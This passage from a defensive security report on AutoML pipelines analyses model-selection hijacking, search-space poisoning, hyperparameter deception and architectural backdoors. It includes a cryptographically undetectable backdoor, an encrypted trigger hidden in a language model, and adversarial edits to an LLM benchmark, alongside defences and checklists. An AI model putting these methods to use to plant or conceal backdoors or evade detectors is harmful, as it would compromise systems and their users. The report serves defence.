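\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} - H\right)^2,
\qquad
H = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \alpha_c\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{valid}}(c, S_{\text{gen}})
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly the rebuilt examples match the originals, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the lists of numbers are from the bell shape, $C$ is the set of candidates and $S_{\text{gen}}$ is the generated data. The weight $\alpha_c$ depends on the candidate's hijack metric $m_c$:

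$$
\alpha_c = \frac{m_{\max} - m_c}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}
$$

If three candidates take 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds per prediction, their weights are 1, 0.67 and 0. The generator is rewarded most for examples that the fastest candidate gets wrong and not at all for examples that the slowest gets wrong. With enough of these examples, the slowest candidate should look best.

Because of the square in the formula, the loss is lowest when $H$ equals the other two terms combined, not when $H$ is as large as possible. A generator can therefore reach a low loss with very poor copies if $H$ is equally large. This may partly explain why the generated examples look almost nothing like real ones. Petrucci and colleagues attribute the poor resemblance to a conflict between copying the data and distorting the scores.

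The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Speech Commands, a dataset of one-second recordings of spoken words. The searches had 180, 42 and 16 candidate neural networks respectively, which differed in learning rate, depth and width. The attacker had the trained candidates in the white-box tests, but knew only their architectures in the black-box tests and so trained substitutes.

The two versions of the paper differ on what else the attacker needs. In the preprint, the attacker knows the training set in both the white-box and black-box settings but can't alter it. The conference version, *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* by Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, describes an attack "without any access to training data, model internals, or system configuration". But its white-box attacker has full access to the models, and its black-box attacker knows the architectures. The preprint's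 account fits the method better, because the method trains the generator on the training data. For the company's threat model, this means the attacker must know a good deal more than the criminal group does.

### What the averages hide

The preprint reports an average success rate of 75.42% and an average increase of 83.33% in latency, the time a prediction takes. The table gives the results behind the latency figure. Each number is the value for the model selected under attack divided by the value for the model selected without it, so anything above 1 is worse for the victim.

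| What the attack targeted | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on clean data, white-box | 21.27 | 1.12 | 4.14 |
| Loss on clean data, black-box | 21.27 | 1.18 | 2.32 |
| Latency, white-box | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Latency, black-box | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On MNIST, the chosen model was 3.8 times slower. In the white-box tests on the other two datasets, the attack backfired and the search chose a faster model than usual. The six latency ratios average 1.83, which matches the reported 83.33% increase. Without MNIST, the average is 0.84, a 16% decrease in latency.

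The attack on accuracy looks more consistent partly because of how the study defines success. An attack succeeds if the chosen model has a higher hijack metric than the normal winner, by any amount. When the metric is loss on the original validation set, the normal winner has the lowest value by definition, so choosing any other model counts as a success. The headline success rate gives equal weight to 66 results, 18 of which use this metric. Excluding those 18 lowers the rate to about 67%.

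The researchers tried the latency attack on each full set of candidate models and on smaller groups within it, such as candidates with the same learning rate. With white-box knowledge, they got a slower model selected in 24 of 25 groups on MNIST, but only 4 of 9 on CIFAR-10 and 3 of 7 on Speech Commands.

All the ratios in the table come from replacing the entire validation set. A search scored only on meaningless data would choose roughly at random, and some of the 180 MNIST networks were probably far worse than the best one. Neither version reports a comparison with plain noise, so it's hard to know how much of the effect came from MOSHI's design. The preprint also appears to report that every attack on MNIST led to the same model, whichever property it targeted. If so, the slow model also had 21 times the normal loss, which a single test on clean data would reveal. Yet Pajola and colleagues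 report a negligible effect on classification except when classification was the target.

The researchers also tried replacing 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the validation data. On the two image datasets, they saw no clear advantage in replacing all of the data rather than part of it, while results on speech were erratic. Even a 10% rate would mean replacing 200 of the company's 2,000 validation files, five times as many as it plans for. The researchers left cross-validation for later work.

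MOSHI therefore shows that an attacker can sometimes use the validation set to pursue goals other than low accuracy, but not that an outsider could do so by submitting a few working programs. For the company, seven well-chosen files in a close contest between models are a more realistic danger than a generator that replaces hundreds of files.

### Building a trusted set

The most useful defence is to score the finalists on files that outsiders didn't supply. The company could get harmless programs directly from their makers and malware from its own investigations of infections at its customers, then have two analysts label each file independently. It shouldn't just pick normal-looking files from the threat intelligence platform, because a skilled attacker's files will look normal too.

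How clean such a set must be depends on how it is used. Some defences use it to learn what clean data look like, then search for files that differ. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that these defences can fail completely. A single poisoned example in the set made one detector worse than guessing, and a poisoned share of 1% cut another detector's AUC, a measure of how well it separates poisoned examples from clean ones, by almost 40%. Comparing candidates by their number of correct answers tolerates more bad files, because each one can change the gap between two candidates' counts by at most 2.

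*SAGE* (2026) proposes a small verified set containing both clean examples and confirmed poisoned ones, labelled as such. Investigations of attacks produce both kinds, but most defences discard the poisoned ones. The company shouldn't use known poisoned files to rank candidates, but it can keep them separately and use them to test its other checks.

The main drawback is the labour. If each file takes 15 minutes of analysts' time, 500 files take 125 hours and 2,000 take 500 hours. A smaller set takes less time but is more likely to favour the worse candidate by chance. If A is really better than B by 0.6 points and the two disagree on 5% of files, B would come out ahead about one time in ten with 2,000 trusted files and about one time in four with 500.

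Repeated use of the trusted set makes this worse. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) report that in about 10% of cases, tuning selected a configuration that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. *GeNeX* links the risk to the number of validation queries and to small, unrepresentative validation sets. A search that trains 64 candidates and checks each 50 times would use the same 500 files 3,200 times. The company can avoid this by scoring candidates on submitted files during the search and saving the trusted set for the finalists, though the search might then eliminate a good candidate before the trusted set is used.

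Files from the company's own sources may also differ from what its customers encounter. If its investigations mostly involve ransomware, for example, the trusted set will favour candidates that are good at detecting ransomware. The company should compare the set's mix of file types and malware families with the mix in its customers' recent reports, and add files of any kind that is underrepresented.

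It would be better for a company with few trusted files to keep even 200 apart for the final test, and accept a rough estimate, than to use the same files for both selection and the final test. If someone has tampered with the trusted set, a final test on the same files will repeat the error instead of revealing it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found significant overfitting on every benchmark, but the effect was mild compared with the variation from splitting the data differently, and the same settings often did best on the validation and test sets. This offers some support for reusing the files, but only when nobody has tampered with them.

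### Guarding the trusted set

A trusted set is a good target because it is small and many decisions depend on it. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partners in several countries, gives general advice on protecting data. It recommends recording where data came from, checking cryptographic hashes, and limiting access. It also recommends that whoever changes the data digitally sign the new version, and that a signed, append-only log record every change. New data and user feedback should, it advises, meet the same security standards as training data.

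The company could store the trusted files on a separate system that the search software can't read. The software submits its final candidate models, and the system checks the hashes, scores the models and returns only the results. No employee should be able to change a label alone. This adds work to every correction, and the company will have many to make, because analysts sometimes discover that a program labeled harmless is malicious.

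Hashes and signatures prove that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not that its label was right. They also don't keep the files secret, so the company should restrict read access as well as write access, and replace some of the files regularly.

### Bounded scores and safe margins

Even a carefully labeled trusted set may contain a few wrong labels, so the company should choose a score that limits how much one file can affect the result. The Brier score is a good alternative to log loss. For two classes, it is $(1 - p)^2$, where $p$ is again the probability given to the correct label, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Another option is to clip the probabilities before computing log loss, treating anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%.

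The table shows four scores computed on the file that reversed the earlier ranking. The scores use different units, so the important comparison is between the two numeric columns.

| Score | Effect of that file on the total gap | Largest effect of any added file |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Log loss | 9.21 | No limit |
| Log loss, clipped at 1% and 99% | 0 | 4.60 |
| Brier score | 0.02 | 1 |

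Clipping cancels the effect of this file, but a file to which A gives 1% and B gives 99% would still erase A's lead of 4 units. The Brier score has the same limits per file as accuracy, so the margin rule works for it unchanged.

Bounded scores such as the Brier score and accuracy ignore some differences that may matter. An antivirus product scans millions of files, so a candidate whose high-confidence predictions are wrong once in a million is much better than one whose high-confidence predictions are wrong once in a hundred. Log loss separates the two clearly, the Brier score barely does, and accuracy doesn't. The company can keep log loss as a training objective and use a bounded score only to pick the winner.

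Next, the company should apply the margin rule. If it allows for two wrong labels among 500 trusted files, the winner needs a lead of at least five files, or 1 percentage point. Leads will often be smaller, leaving a group of candidates that the data can't safely separate. The company could then choose the fastest, or the one closest to its current model, if it set this tie-break before seeing the scores.

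This approach can reduce accuracy. On correctly labelled files, the top scorer can make at most $2k$ more errors than the best candidate. Another member of the group can make up to $4k$ more, because it may trail the top scorer by $2k$. With 500 files and two wrong labels, those limits are 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points. If the company can't accept losses that large, it needs more trusted files.

### Limits on speed and cost

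Even with a bounded score and a wide margin, a search can pick a slow model, because accuracy doesn't measure speed. The company should set limits on prediction time, memory and running cost before the search and reject any candidate that exceeds them, whatever its score. Suppose the usual winner takes 10 milliseconds per file and the limit is 20. A model that takes 3.8 times as long would need 38 milliseconds and be rejected. The limit caps the slowdown, but an attacker could still steer the search to a model that takes 19 milliseconds.

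The limits should come from outside the search. Zhang and Zhao corrected their comparison of AutoML tools by having a separate program enforce the deadline and giving each tool an equal, fixed share of the machine. The company can measure prediction time in the same way, on the hardware its customers use. It should check the slowest files as well as the average, because Petrucci and colleagues describe inputs that Shumailov and colleagues designed to make some models unusually slow and energy-intensive.

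A strict limit may exclude the most accurate candidate, especially if it is a large ensemble. The company can estimate the lost accuracy by scoring the rejected candidates too. If the best of them gains 0.3 points but takes four times as long, the company can deliberately decide whether the gain is worth the extra time to the business.

### Looking for unusual files

The last defence is to inspect the validation files. MOSHI's samples are an easy case because they barely resemble real data. Petrucci and colleagues suggest that a detector such as MagNet, built to catch altered inputs to deployed models, might detect them. They didn't test this, and they expect later attacks to produce more realistic samples.

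Attackers can make subtle changes to test data that affect one candidate much more than its rivals. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models. They replaced words while trying to preserve the meaning, and looked for edits that made one model fail while two others still answered correctly. When they targeted Mistral-7B, its accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%.

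Even a simpler attack, which didn't check the effect on other models, cut Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 74% to 52%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only to 60% and took first place. The study was small, some of its other results cover only chemistry questions, and the attacker could see the probabilities inside each model. But the edited questions still looked like questions, and a filter that flags items every model fails would miss many of them. In the company's case, an attacker might add harmless bytes to a malicious program so that only candidate A misses it.

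It therefore makes more sense for the company to start with the files that only A or only B gets right, since these account for the 12-file lead. If the two disagree on 100 of the 2,000 files, reviewing those takes 25 hours at 15 minutes per file, compared with 500 hours for the whole set. Analysts should review the files that favour A as carefully as those that favour B, without knowing which is which. Otherwise they may correct only the errors that hurt the candidate they prefer.

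New malware often looks strange, and a validation set without it will favour candidates that recognise only familiar threats. The company should therefore not remove files just because they look strange. It should remove a file only when an analyst finds a wrong label or evidence of tampering, and then score all the finalists again.

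## Checking search spaces, architectures and outside services

The antivirus company's threat model assumes that the company's staff, the AutoML software and the pretrained weights can be trusted. If that assumption is wrong, an attacker can spoil the search or plant a backdoor without altering any file in the dataset.

### Useless entries in the search space

The search space is often a list in a configuration file or in a package's default settings. Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021), in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, tested the effect of adding bad entries to that list. They attacked Efficient NAS (ENAS), in which a small network, the controller, designs image classifiers layer by layer. For each layer, the controller picks an operation from the search space. It receives the classifier's validation accuracy as a reward, so it learns to pick better operations. All the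 classifiers share one set of weights so that ENAS doesn't have to train each one separately.

Wu and colleagues expected a single bad operation to do little harm because the controller would learn to avoid it, so they added many copies. With six useful and six useless operations, a controller that still picks at random would design a 12-layer network without a useless one only once in 4,096 attempts on average.

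They ran ENAS for 300 passes over CIFAR-10 with each altered search space. The attacker needed no knowledge of the images.

| Added operation | What it does | Test error, few copies | Test error, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Identity | Passes its input on unchanged | 27.3% (6 copies) | 69.2% (300 copies) |
| Transposed convolution | Roughly undoes a convolution | 24.3% (2 copies) | 65.4% (100 copies) |
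| Dropout at 90% | Sets 90% of values to zero at random | 34.7% (6 copies) | 82.1% (300 copies) |

Adding two transposed convolutions slightly lowered the error, so a difference of about a percentage point means little. Mixing the operations was more efficient than repeating one. Adding 20 copies of a set containing all the operations raised the error to 65.6%, and adding 50 copies did not raise it further.

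The same researchers later reduced the number of bad entries from three hundred, which would be hard to miss, to two. In *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021) added a dropout operation that erases everything and a convolution whose nine sampling points lie 50 pixels apart, so that eight of them fall outside a 32-pixel image. Test error rose from 19.8% to 90.0%, the error rate of random guessing with ten classes.

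The number of bad entries can't explain this, because six copies of total dropout without the stretched convolution produced an error of only 37.6%. Saxena and colleagues note that total dropout can produce zeros or invalid numbers. An invalid number in the shared weights would probably spread to every classifier that uses them.

Wu and colleagues also attribute the success of their attack to the shared weights. Software that trains each candidate separately, as most searches over boosted trees and linear models do, should therefore be much less vulnerable, because a useless candidate would score badly and not be selected. The attacker would mainly waste computing time. If half of 64 candidates are useless, the company trains all 64 but has only 32 worth comparing.

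These attacks sabotage the model, and a classifier that is wrong 90% of the time won't reach customers. An attacker trying to avoid detection would add a building block that works well but contains a dormant trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) lists this among the ways to poison a search space. The company should keep an approved copy of the search space, compare it with the one the software loads, and have someone explain every new or repeated entry.

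### Search settings that decide the winner

An employee can also favour a candidate by choosing the range of settings the search tries. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, demonstrated this with optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. They repeated an influential comparison by Wilson and colleagues between stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The search tried a grid of learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD performed better on CIFAR-10.

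Cooper and colleagues then also tuned $\epsilon$, a constant in Adam, and the advantage disappeared. The best values of $\epsilon$ were very large, and their later search covered $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$. At such values Adam takes nearly the same steps as SGD with momentum, so a tie isn't surprising.

Statistical tests don't protect against an unfairly chosen search grid, because they measure how much results vary by chance within one search, not how they would change with a different grid. A trusted set doesn't help either, because the comparison can be unfair even when every score is correct.

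Cooper and colleagues call this hyperparameter deception. They model it with an imaginary demon that can run searches with any settings and seeds, delete the records it dislikes, and show the rest to a reader. The demon has a limited computing time $t$ and can't control the random numbers that a seed produces. In their notation, $\Diamond_t\, q$ means that the demon can bring about $q$ within an average time of $t$, and $\mathcal{B}p$ means that the reader concludes $p$. The reader is safe from deception if, for every claim $p$,

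$$
\neg\left(\Diamond_t\, \mathcal{B}p \;\wedge\; \Diamond_t\, \mathcal{B}\neg p\right)
$$

Suppose $p$ is "boosted trees beat the random forest". The condition requires that if the demon can make the reader believe $p$, it can't make the same reader believe the opposite with the same amount of computing.

One way to meet the condition is to accept $p$ only when the evidence supports it and no search within time $t$ could have supported the opposite. Checking that directly is usually impractical. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a defence for random search, which draws settings at random from a chosen distribution. The company would run $K \times R$ trials, divide them into $R$ groups of $K$, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

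$$
R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\, e^{\gamma K}}{K}}
$$

The number $\gamma$ limits the demon's choice of distribution, so that no setting is more than $e^{\gamma}$ times as likely under one permitted distribution as under another. If each trial takes one unit of time, $t$ is 10,000, $K$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the company needs 53 groups, or 530 trials, to defend against a demon that can run 10,000 trials. If $\gamma$ is 1, the company needs almost 47,000 trials, which is more than the demon can run. So the proof is useful only if the company has already agreed closely on which settings are reasonable.

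In their own test, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the theorem's requirement of unanimity, so its guarantee doesn't apply. They ran 200 trials for each optimiser, repeatedly took a small random sample of the results, and recorded the majority conclusion each time. SGD failed to beat Adam in 78.8% of 10,000 repetitions. That is enough to conclude that SGD isn't better if the threshold is 75% agreement, but an 80% threshold allows no conclusion.

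*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) restates the advice and adds that reproducibility isn't enough. An employee who gives boosted trees a poor range of learning rates will get the same unfair result every time. The company should fix the ranges, the number of trials per model family and the seeds before the run, and keep records of every run, including abandoned ones. If the best setting for a losing family lies at the edge of its range, the company should widen the range and search again.

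### Backdoors in the architecture

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor built into a downloaded architecture survives retraining from scratch, which replaces only the weights.

In the basic design, a second path runs from the input to the output alongside the normal one:

$$
\text{output}(x) = f_{\theta}(x) + b(x)
$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the normal path $f$, but the hidden path $b$ consists of fixed operations with no weights, so retraining on clean data from new weights does not change it. The hidden path outputs almost nothing for ordinary inputs, but for inputs with the trigger it outputs a value large enough to override the output of $f$.

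Childress and colleagues cite later work by Langford and colleagues, who reset a network's weights and retrained it on clean images. Their architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a backdoor planted through the training data worked less than 2% of the time. Professional reviewers who read the network's code noticed the extra branch only 37% of the time.

### Searching for a vulnerable architecture

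An attacker can also use architecture search to find a vulnerable design. Several of the researchers who compared searched and hand-designed networks also worked on *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which presents an attack called EVAS. EVAS looks for an architecture made entirely of ordinary operations that is unusually easy to fool. The attacker publishes this architecture as a good design, and the victim trains it on clean data.

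In EVAS, a second network, the generator, makes a different small change to each image instead of adding one fixed trigger. Each change is designed to make the classifier choose the attacker's class. The attacker wants a classifier architecture that makes this generator easy to train.

Training a classifier and a generator for every candidate would take too long, so EVAS estimates the difficulty with a mathematical object called the neural tangent kernel. Its eigenvalues show how fast training progresses in different directions. EVAS computes their ratio,

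$$
\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}
$$

for the generator attached to an untrained classifier. A small $\kappa$ means that the generator learns at similar speeds in every direction and should train easily. Pang and colleagues measured 900 random architectures and found that those with a low $\kappa$ were much easier to attack, while $\kappa$ had little connection with clean accuracy. EVAS then repeatedly takes the architecture with the lowest $\kappa$ from a small sample, replaces one operation at random, and keeps the result in its pool of candidates.

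The table compares the architecture it found with ResNet18 (a standard hand-designed network) and two random architectures on CIFAR-10. For the last column, the researchers kept the old generator but retrained the classifier from scratch with a new seed.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 94.3% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ResNet18 | 96.1% | 59.7% | 31.2% |
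| Random I | 91.9% | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Random II | 92.1% | 47.0% | 45.0% |

The last column is closest to the threat Pang and colleagues describe, because an attacker who only publishes an architecture won't normally have the victim's trained weights. In that column, EVAS had a clear lead on CIFAR-10. Its lead on CIFAR-100 was smaller, with a success rate of 49.5% compared with 44.4% for ResNet18.

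The generator fooled ResNet18 59.7% of the time, although nobody had planted anything in that network, so "backdoor" is a doubtful word for this attack. EVAS seems to find designs with more of a weakness that ordinary networks already have, whereas only the attacker can use a backdoor. The EVAS network was also less accurate than ResNet18 on all three datasets in the study, so a company that compared it with a standard network would have had a reason to reject it.

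Small changes to the design had a large effect on the attack's success. Pang and colleagues kept the same connections and tried different combinations of two convolution sizes. Changing a single convolution raised the attack's success rate from 54.0% to 87.1%, while clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Some of that increase may be due to chance in training, but it would be hard to tell from the two designs which was more dangerous.

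### What the defences can find

Pang and colleagues tried three standard defences on EVAS, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that pushes images of every other class into one target class. It flags a class when its anomaly score exceeds 2, but EVAS scored between 0.6 and 0.9. STRIP blends each incoming image with a clean one and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously confident. It scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at separating triggered images from clean ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Both methods look for a trigger that works on many images, but EVAS makes a new trigger for each image.

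The third defence, Fine-Pruning, removes rarely used neurons and then trains the network a little more. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack's success rate from 81.5% to 72.6% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 90.5%. It did better on ImageNet16, a set of tiny photographs in 120 classes, where the attack's success rate fell from 55.8% to 32.6%.

A hard-wired path is easier to deal with than a weakness spread across the whole design. Childress and colleagues describe four ways to look for such a path and recommend combining them.

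| Method | What it can find | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the exported network with the intended design | Extra branches and unfamiliar operations | The intended design is itself malicious |
| Search for inputs that cause sudden changes in the answer | A trigger that works | Triggers that need several conditions at once |
| Study which parts of the input the network relies on | Attention fixed on one small pattern | Triggers without a clear location |
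| Prove that no small change activates the branch | Absence of a trigger within the tested range | Large networks, for which the proof takes too long |

The comparison should use the file the company will deploy, because a malicious conversion tool can add a branch to the network after training. Childress and colleagues cite ImpNet, an attack that leaves the source code clean and inserts its trigger detector while a compiler translates the network for a particular device.

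A company that finds a hidden branch can remove it. According to the survey, removing the branch from Bober-Irizar's network lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 2% and left clean accuracy intact. If the rate falls only partway, there is probably another branch. EVAS has no comparable branch to remove. Childress and colleagues describe it as selecting a dormant hard-wired branch, but Pang and colleagues suggest only that certain combinations of ordinary convolutions act as shortcuts for recognising triggers.

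*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme of tests for backdoors in model weights run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its teams inspected trained models in two main ways. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has a reference set of similar ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

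Methods developed for images often failed on text, so the company shouldn't assume that a detector built for photographs will work on program files. Reese and colleagues also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and that an attacker can exploit as if someone had planted them. They could reduce the danger from a known backdoor but couldn't establish that a repaired model was clean.

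### A backdoor that no efficient test will find

Part of this difficulty may be permanent. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest training service can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

Their first construction works for any type of model and uses digital signatures, the method by which a computer checks that a software update comes from its maker. The service creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. It treats one part of each input, $s$, as a possible signature on the rest, $m$. In a program file, $s$ could be some unused bytes. The service trains an honest two-class model $f$, with answers 0 and 1, and delivers this one instead:

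$$
\tilde{f}(m, s) =
\begin{cases}
1 - f(m, s) & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature on } m \\
f(m, s) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Whoever holds the secret key can sign a malicious file and reverse the verdict. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one file on which the two models disagree, so the company would find no difference by testing 2,000 files or even two billion. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography also depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

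This hides the backdoor only from someone limited to sending inputs and reading answers, because an analyst with the model's code could see the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from an analyst who has the complete model and its training data, but it works only for some simple networks. Their first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training fits the layer after it. The service trains the network honestly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden structure.

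For random Fourier feature networks, detecting that structure would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For networks with one layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, the proof assumes that finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't prove the same for boosted trees or for deep networks with ordinary training.

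Childress and colleagues describe later work on larger models, in which Draguns and colleagues compiled an encrypted trigger into a language model's architecture. Even latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal values to draw out hidden behaviour, couldn't reliably activate the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to disable it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the correct answers instead of inspecting the model. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a linear function $h$ of the input, and the defender knows this but not which linear function it is. For any random input $r$,

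$$
h(x) = h(x + r) - h(r)
$$

The defender therefore runs the model on $x + r$ and on $r$, never on $x$ itself, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the defender chooses $r$ suitably, both inputs look random, so a trigger hidden in $x$ has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can repeat the process with new values of $r$ to reduce the error further.

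Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to polynomials and to a class of functions with a few dominant frequencies. The method needs only the model's answers, so it would suit a hosted service. Its weakness is that it assumes the correct answers follow a simple rule of this kind, which nobody has shown for the difference between malicious and harmless programs. A random change to a file's features also may not correspond to any real program.

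### What this means for hosted AutoML

The signature construction exploits the position of a customer who sends data to a hosted AutoML service and receives only predictions. Acceptance tests on ordinary files cannot show that the model is safe.

The company can avoid much of the problem by using the service only to search. It then checks that the winning configuration contains only familiar components and trains the model on its own machines with its own seed. Training one model takes far less computation than training every candidate. The provider could still recommend a poor configuration, but the company would notice a large loss of accuracy when it compared the result with its own baseline.

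If the service won't reveal the configuration, the company has to decide whether to trust the provider. It can ask for proof that the training ran as claimed, which would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data. Childress and colleagues also mention running the same training with several independent providers and comparing the intermediate results. This multiplies the cost and works only if the providers don't collude.

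Sharing a server creates a separate risk, because models often process several inputs together in a batch and one input can affect or expose the results for another. Childress and colleagues report that Küchler and colleagues found 269 public models with this flaw, caused by a misused operation rather than an attack. A customer should ask whether the provider mixes different customers' inputs in one batch.

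### Models from public hubs

AutoML software can also load outside components that the user didn't choose, such as the pretrained models in AutoGluon's recommended preset. Pretrained weights usually come from a public hub like Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model.

The best-documented danger is a model file that attacks the computer that loads it. Many models use Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone opens the file. In February 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company, found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code and had no "unsafe" label. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the code gave an outsider remote access to the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner missed the files because the attackers had used an unusual compression format and damaged the files so that the code ran before the scanner raised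 a warning.

Reports of architectural backdoors on the hub are much less certain. Childress and colleagues write in their introduction that a scanner called Guardian flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models for structures resembling such backdoors. The figures come from *4M Models Scanned* (2025), a post by Guardian's maker, Protect AI, which gives them as totals for every kind of threat. They include files that can run code, which Protect AI flags whatever the code is for. The post gives no separate count for architectural backdoors.

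The survey is also inconsistent about whether any of these backdoors are real. In one passage it calls them suspicious, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the hidden branches, and in another it calls them the first confirmed examples. The scanner's documentation supports the more cautious description. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* explains that the flag for ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, typically means the model has a parallel path from input to output, but it describes no actual case. *PAIT TF 200* gives a similar explanation for TensorFlow files.

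Many harmless networks contain parallel paths, such as skip connections. In the discussion thread *security warning on model.onnx*, a user asked Minish Lab about a flag on one of its models. Minish Lab replied that it believed the flag was a false positive, probably due to the model's unusual structure, and linked to the code that had produced the file. A July 2026 scan by Palo Alto Networks, *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, shows the same flag on a model from Nvidia's account, with the result "Suspicious" and no supporting analysis.

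Other scanners make similar mistakes. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, points to a harmless test file on Hugging Face that existing scanners mark as unsafe, even though the file's name indicates that any detection is a false positive. A company checking a model should treat a flag as a reason to open the model's graph and ask the publisher to explain it. An unflagged model may still be dangerous, as the two files from February 2025 were.

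### Agents that choose and build models

Some AutoML systems now use a language model agent to write the pipeline, and the agent may also pick the packages, download the weights and launch the training. No one seems to have published measurements of an attack on agents in this role. A company can still restrict the agent to approved packages and stored copies of models, and run it on a machine that can't reach the trusted set or the internet.

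### A checklist for outside components

The company should complete the relevant row before a component enters the pipeline, and repeat it after every update.

| Component | Check before use | Reason to refuse | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | Compare every entry with the approved list; train a fixed baseline outside the search | Unexplained or repeated entries; a baseline that beats the winner | An approved entry with a hidden weakness |
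| Search settings | Fix ranges, trials and seeds in advance; keep every record | Missing runs; a loser whose best setting is at the edge of its range | Ranges that look fair but suit one family |
| Architecture | Account for every path from input to output; retrain from scratch; inspect the exported file | A path or operation that nobody can explain | A vulnerable design made of ordinary parts |
| Pretrained weights | Record the publisher, version and hash; open the file on an isolated machine; search for triggers | Code that runs on loading; a publisher who can't explain a flag | A backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger |
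| Hosted service | Obtain the configuration and train the winner in-house | No access to the configuration, if the company can't justify trusting the provider | A poor configuration; any backdoor, if the provider keeps the model |
| Agent | Restrict it to approved packages and models; log its choices | Requests for components outside the list | A bad choice among approved components |

Storing pretrained weights in a format that holds only numbers, such as safetensors, removes the risk that loading them will run code, though the weights can still contain a backdoor. Before doing days of these checks, the company should run the search once without the outside component and compare the two selected models on trusted files. If a pretrained model improves accuracy by only 0.2 points, leaving it out takes less work than trying to show that it is safe.

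## Screening data and limiting what one contributor can change

Even when every outside component is sound, the antivirus company still trains on files that strangers submit. It can defend this data in stages by recording where each file came from, limiting what any one source can contribute, removing duplicates and outliers, checking the labels, and then training so that a few bad files can't change a verdict.

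### Recording and capping sources

For each file, the company should record the account that sent it, the time it arrived, its hash, and each antivirus engine's verdict with the date. The company needs these records to enforce a cap or remove one account's files after an incident, but they don't stop an attack. The company loses no good data by keeping them unless it drops older files that have no record. The records fail when an attacker uses a stolen account, and even an accurate record doesn't show whether the file is poisoned.

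Capping the number of files from each source limits the poisoning budget. With 100 files per account and three undetected accounts, the criminal group has 300 files. A cap of 20 per account would leave it 60, about 48 of them in training. The cap would also remove files from honest contributors. The company's 20,000 files came from at least 200 accounts, and if there were exactly 200, a cap of 20 would leave 4,000 files.

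The group could still submit its 300 files by opening 15 accounts. A cap is therefore only as good as the company's ability to tell when several accounts belong to the same person. Capping files per verified organisation is safer than capping them per email address. The company could also give new accounts a low cap and raise it as their files prove sound, although a patient attacker could submit sound files for a year before sending poisoned ones.

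### Duplicates and outliers

The company should look for duplicates among the feature rows as well as the raw files, because adding a few unused bytes to a file changes its hash but may leave its features the same. Removing copies weakens Alparslan's copied-row attack but doesn't stop it, because the attack often works with a single mislabeled copy.

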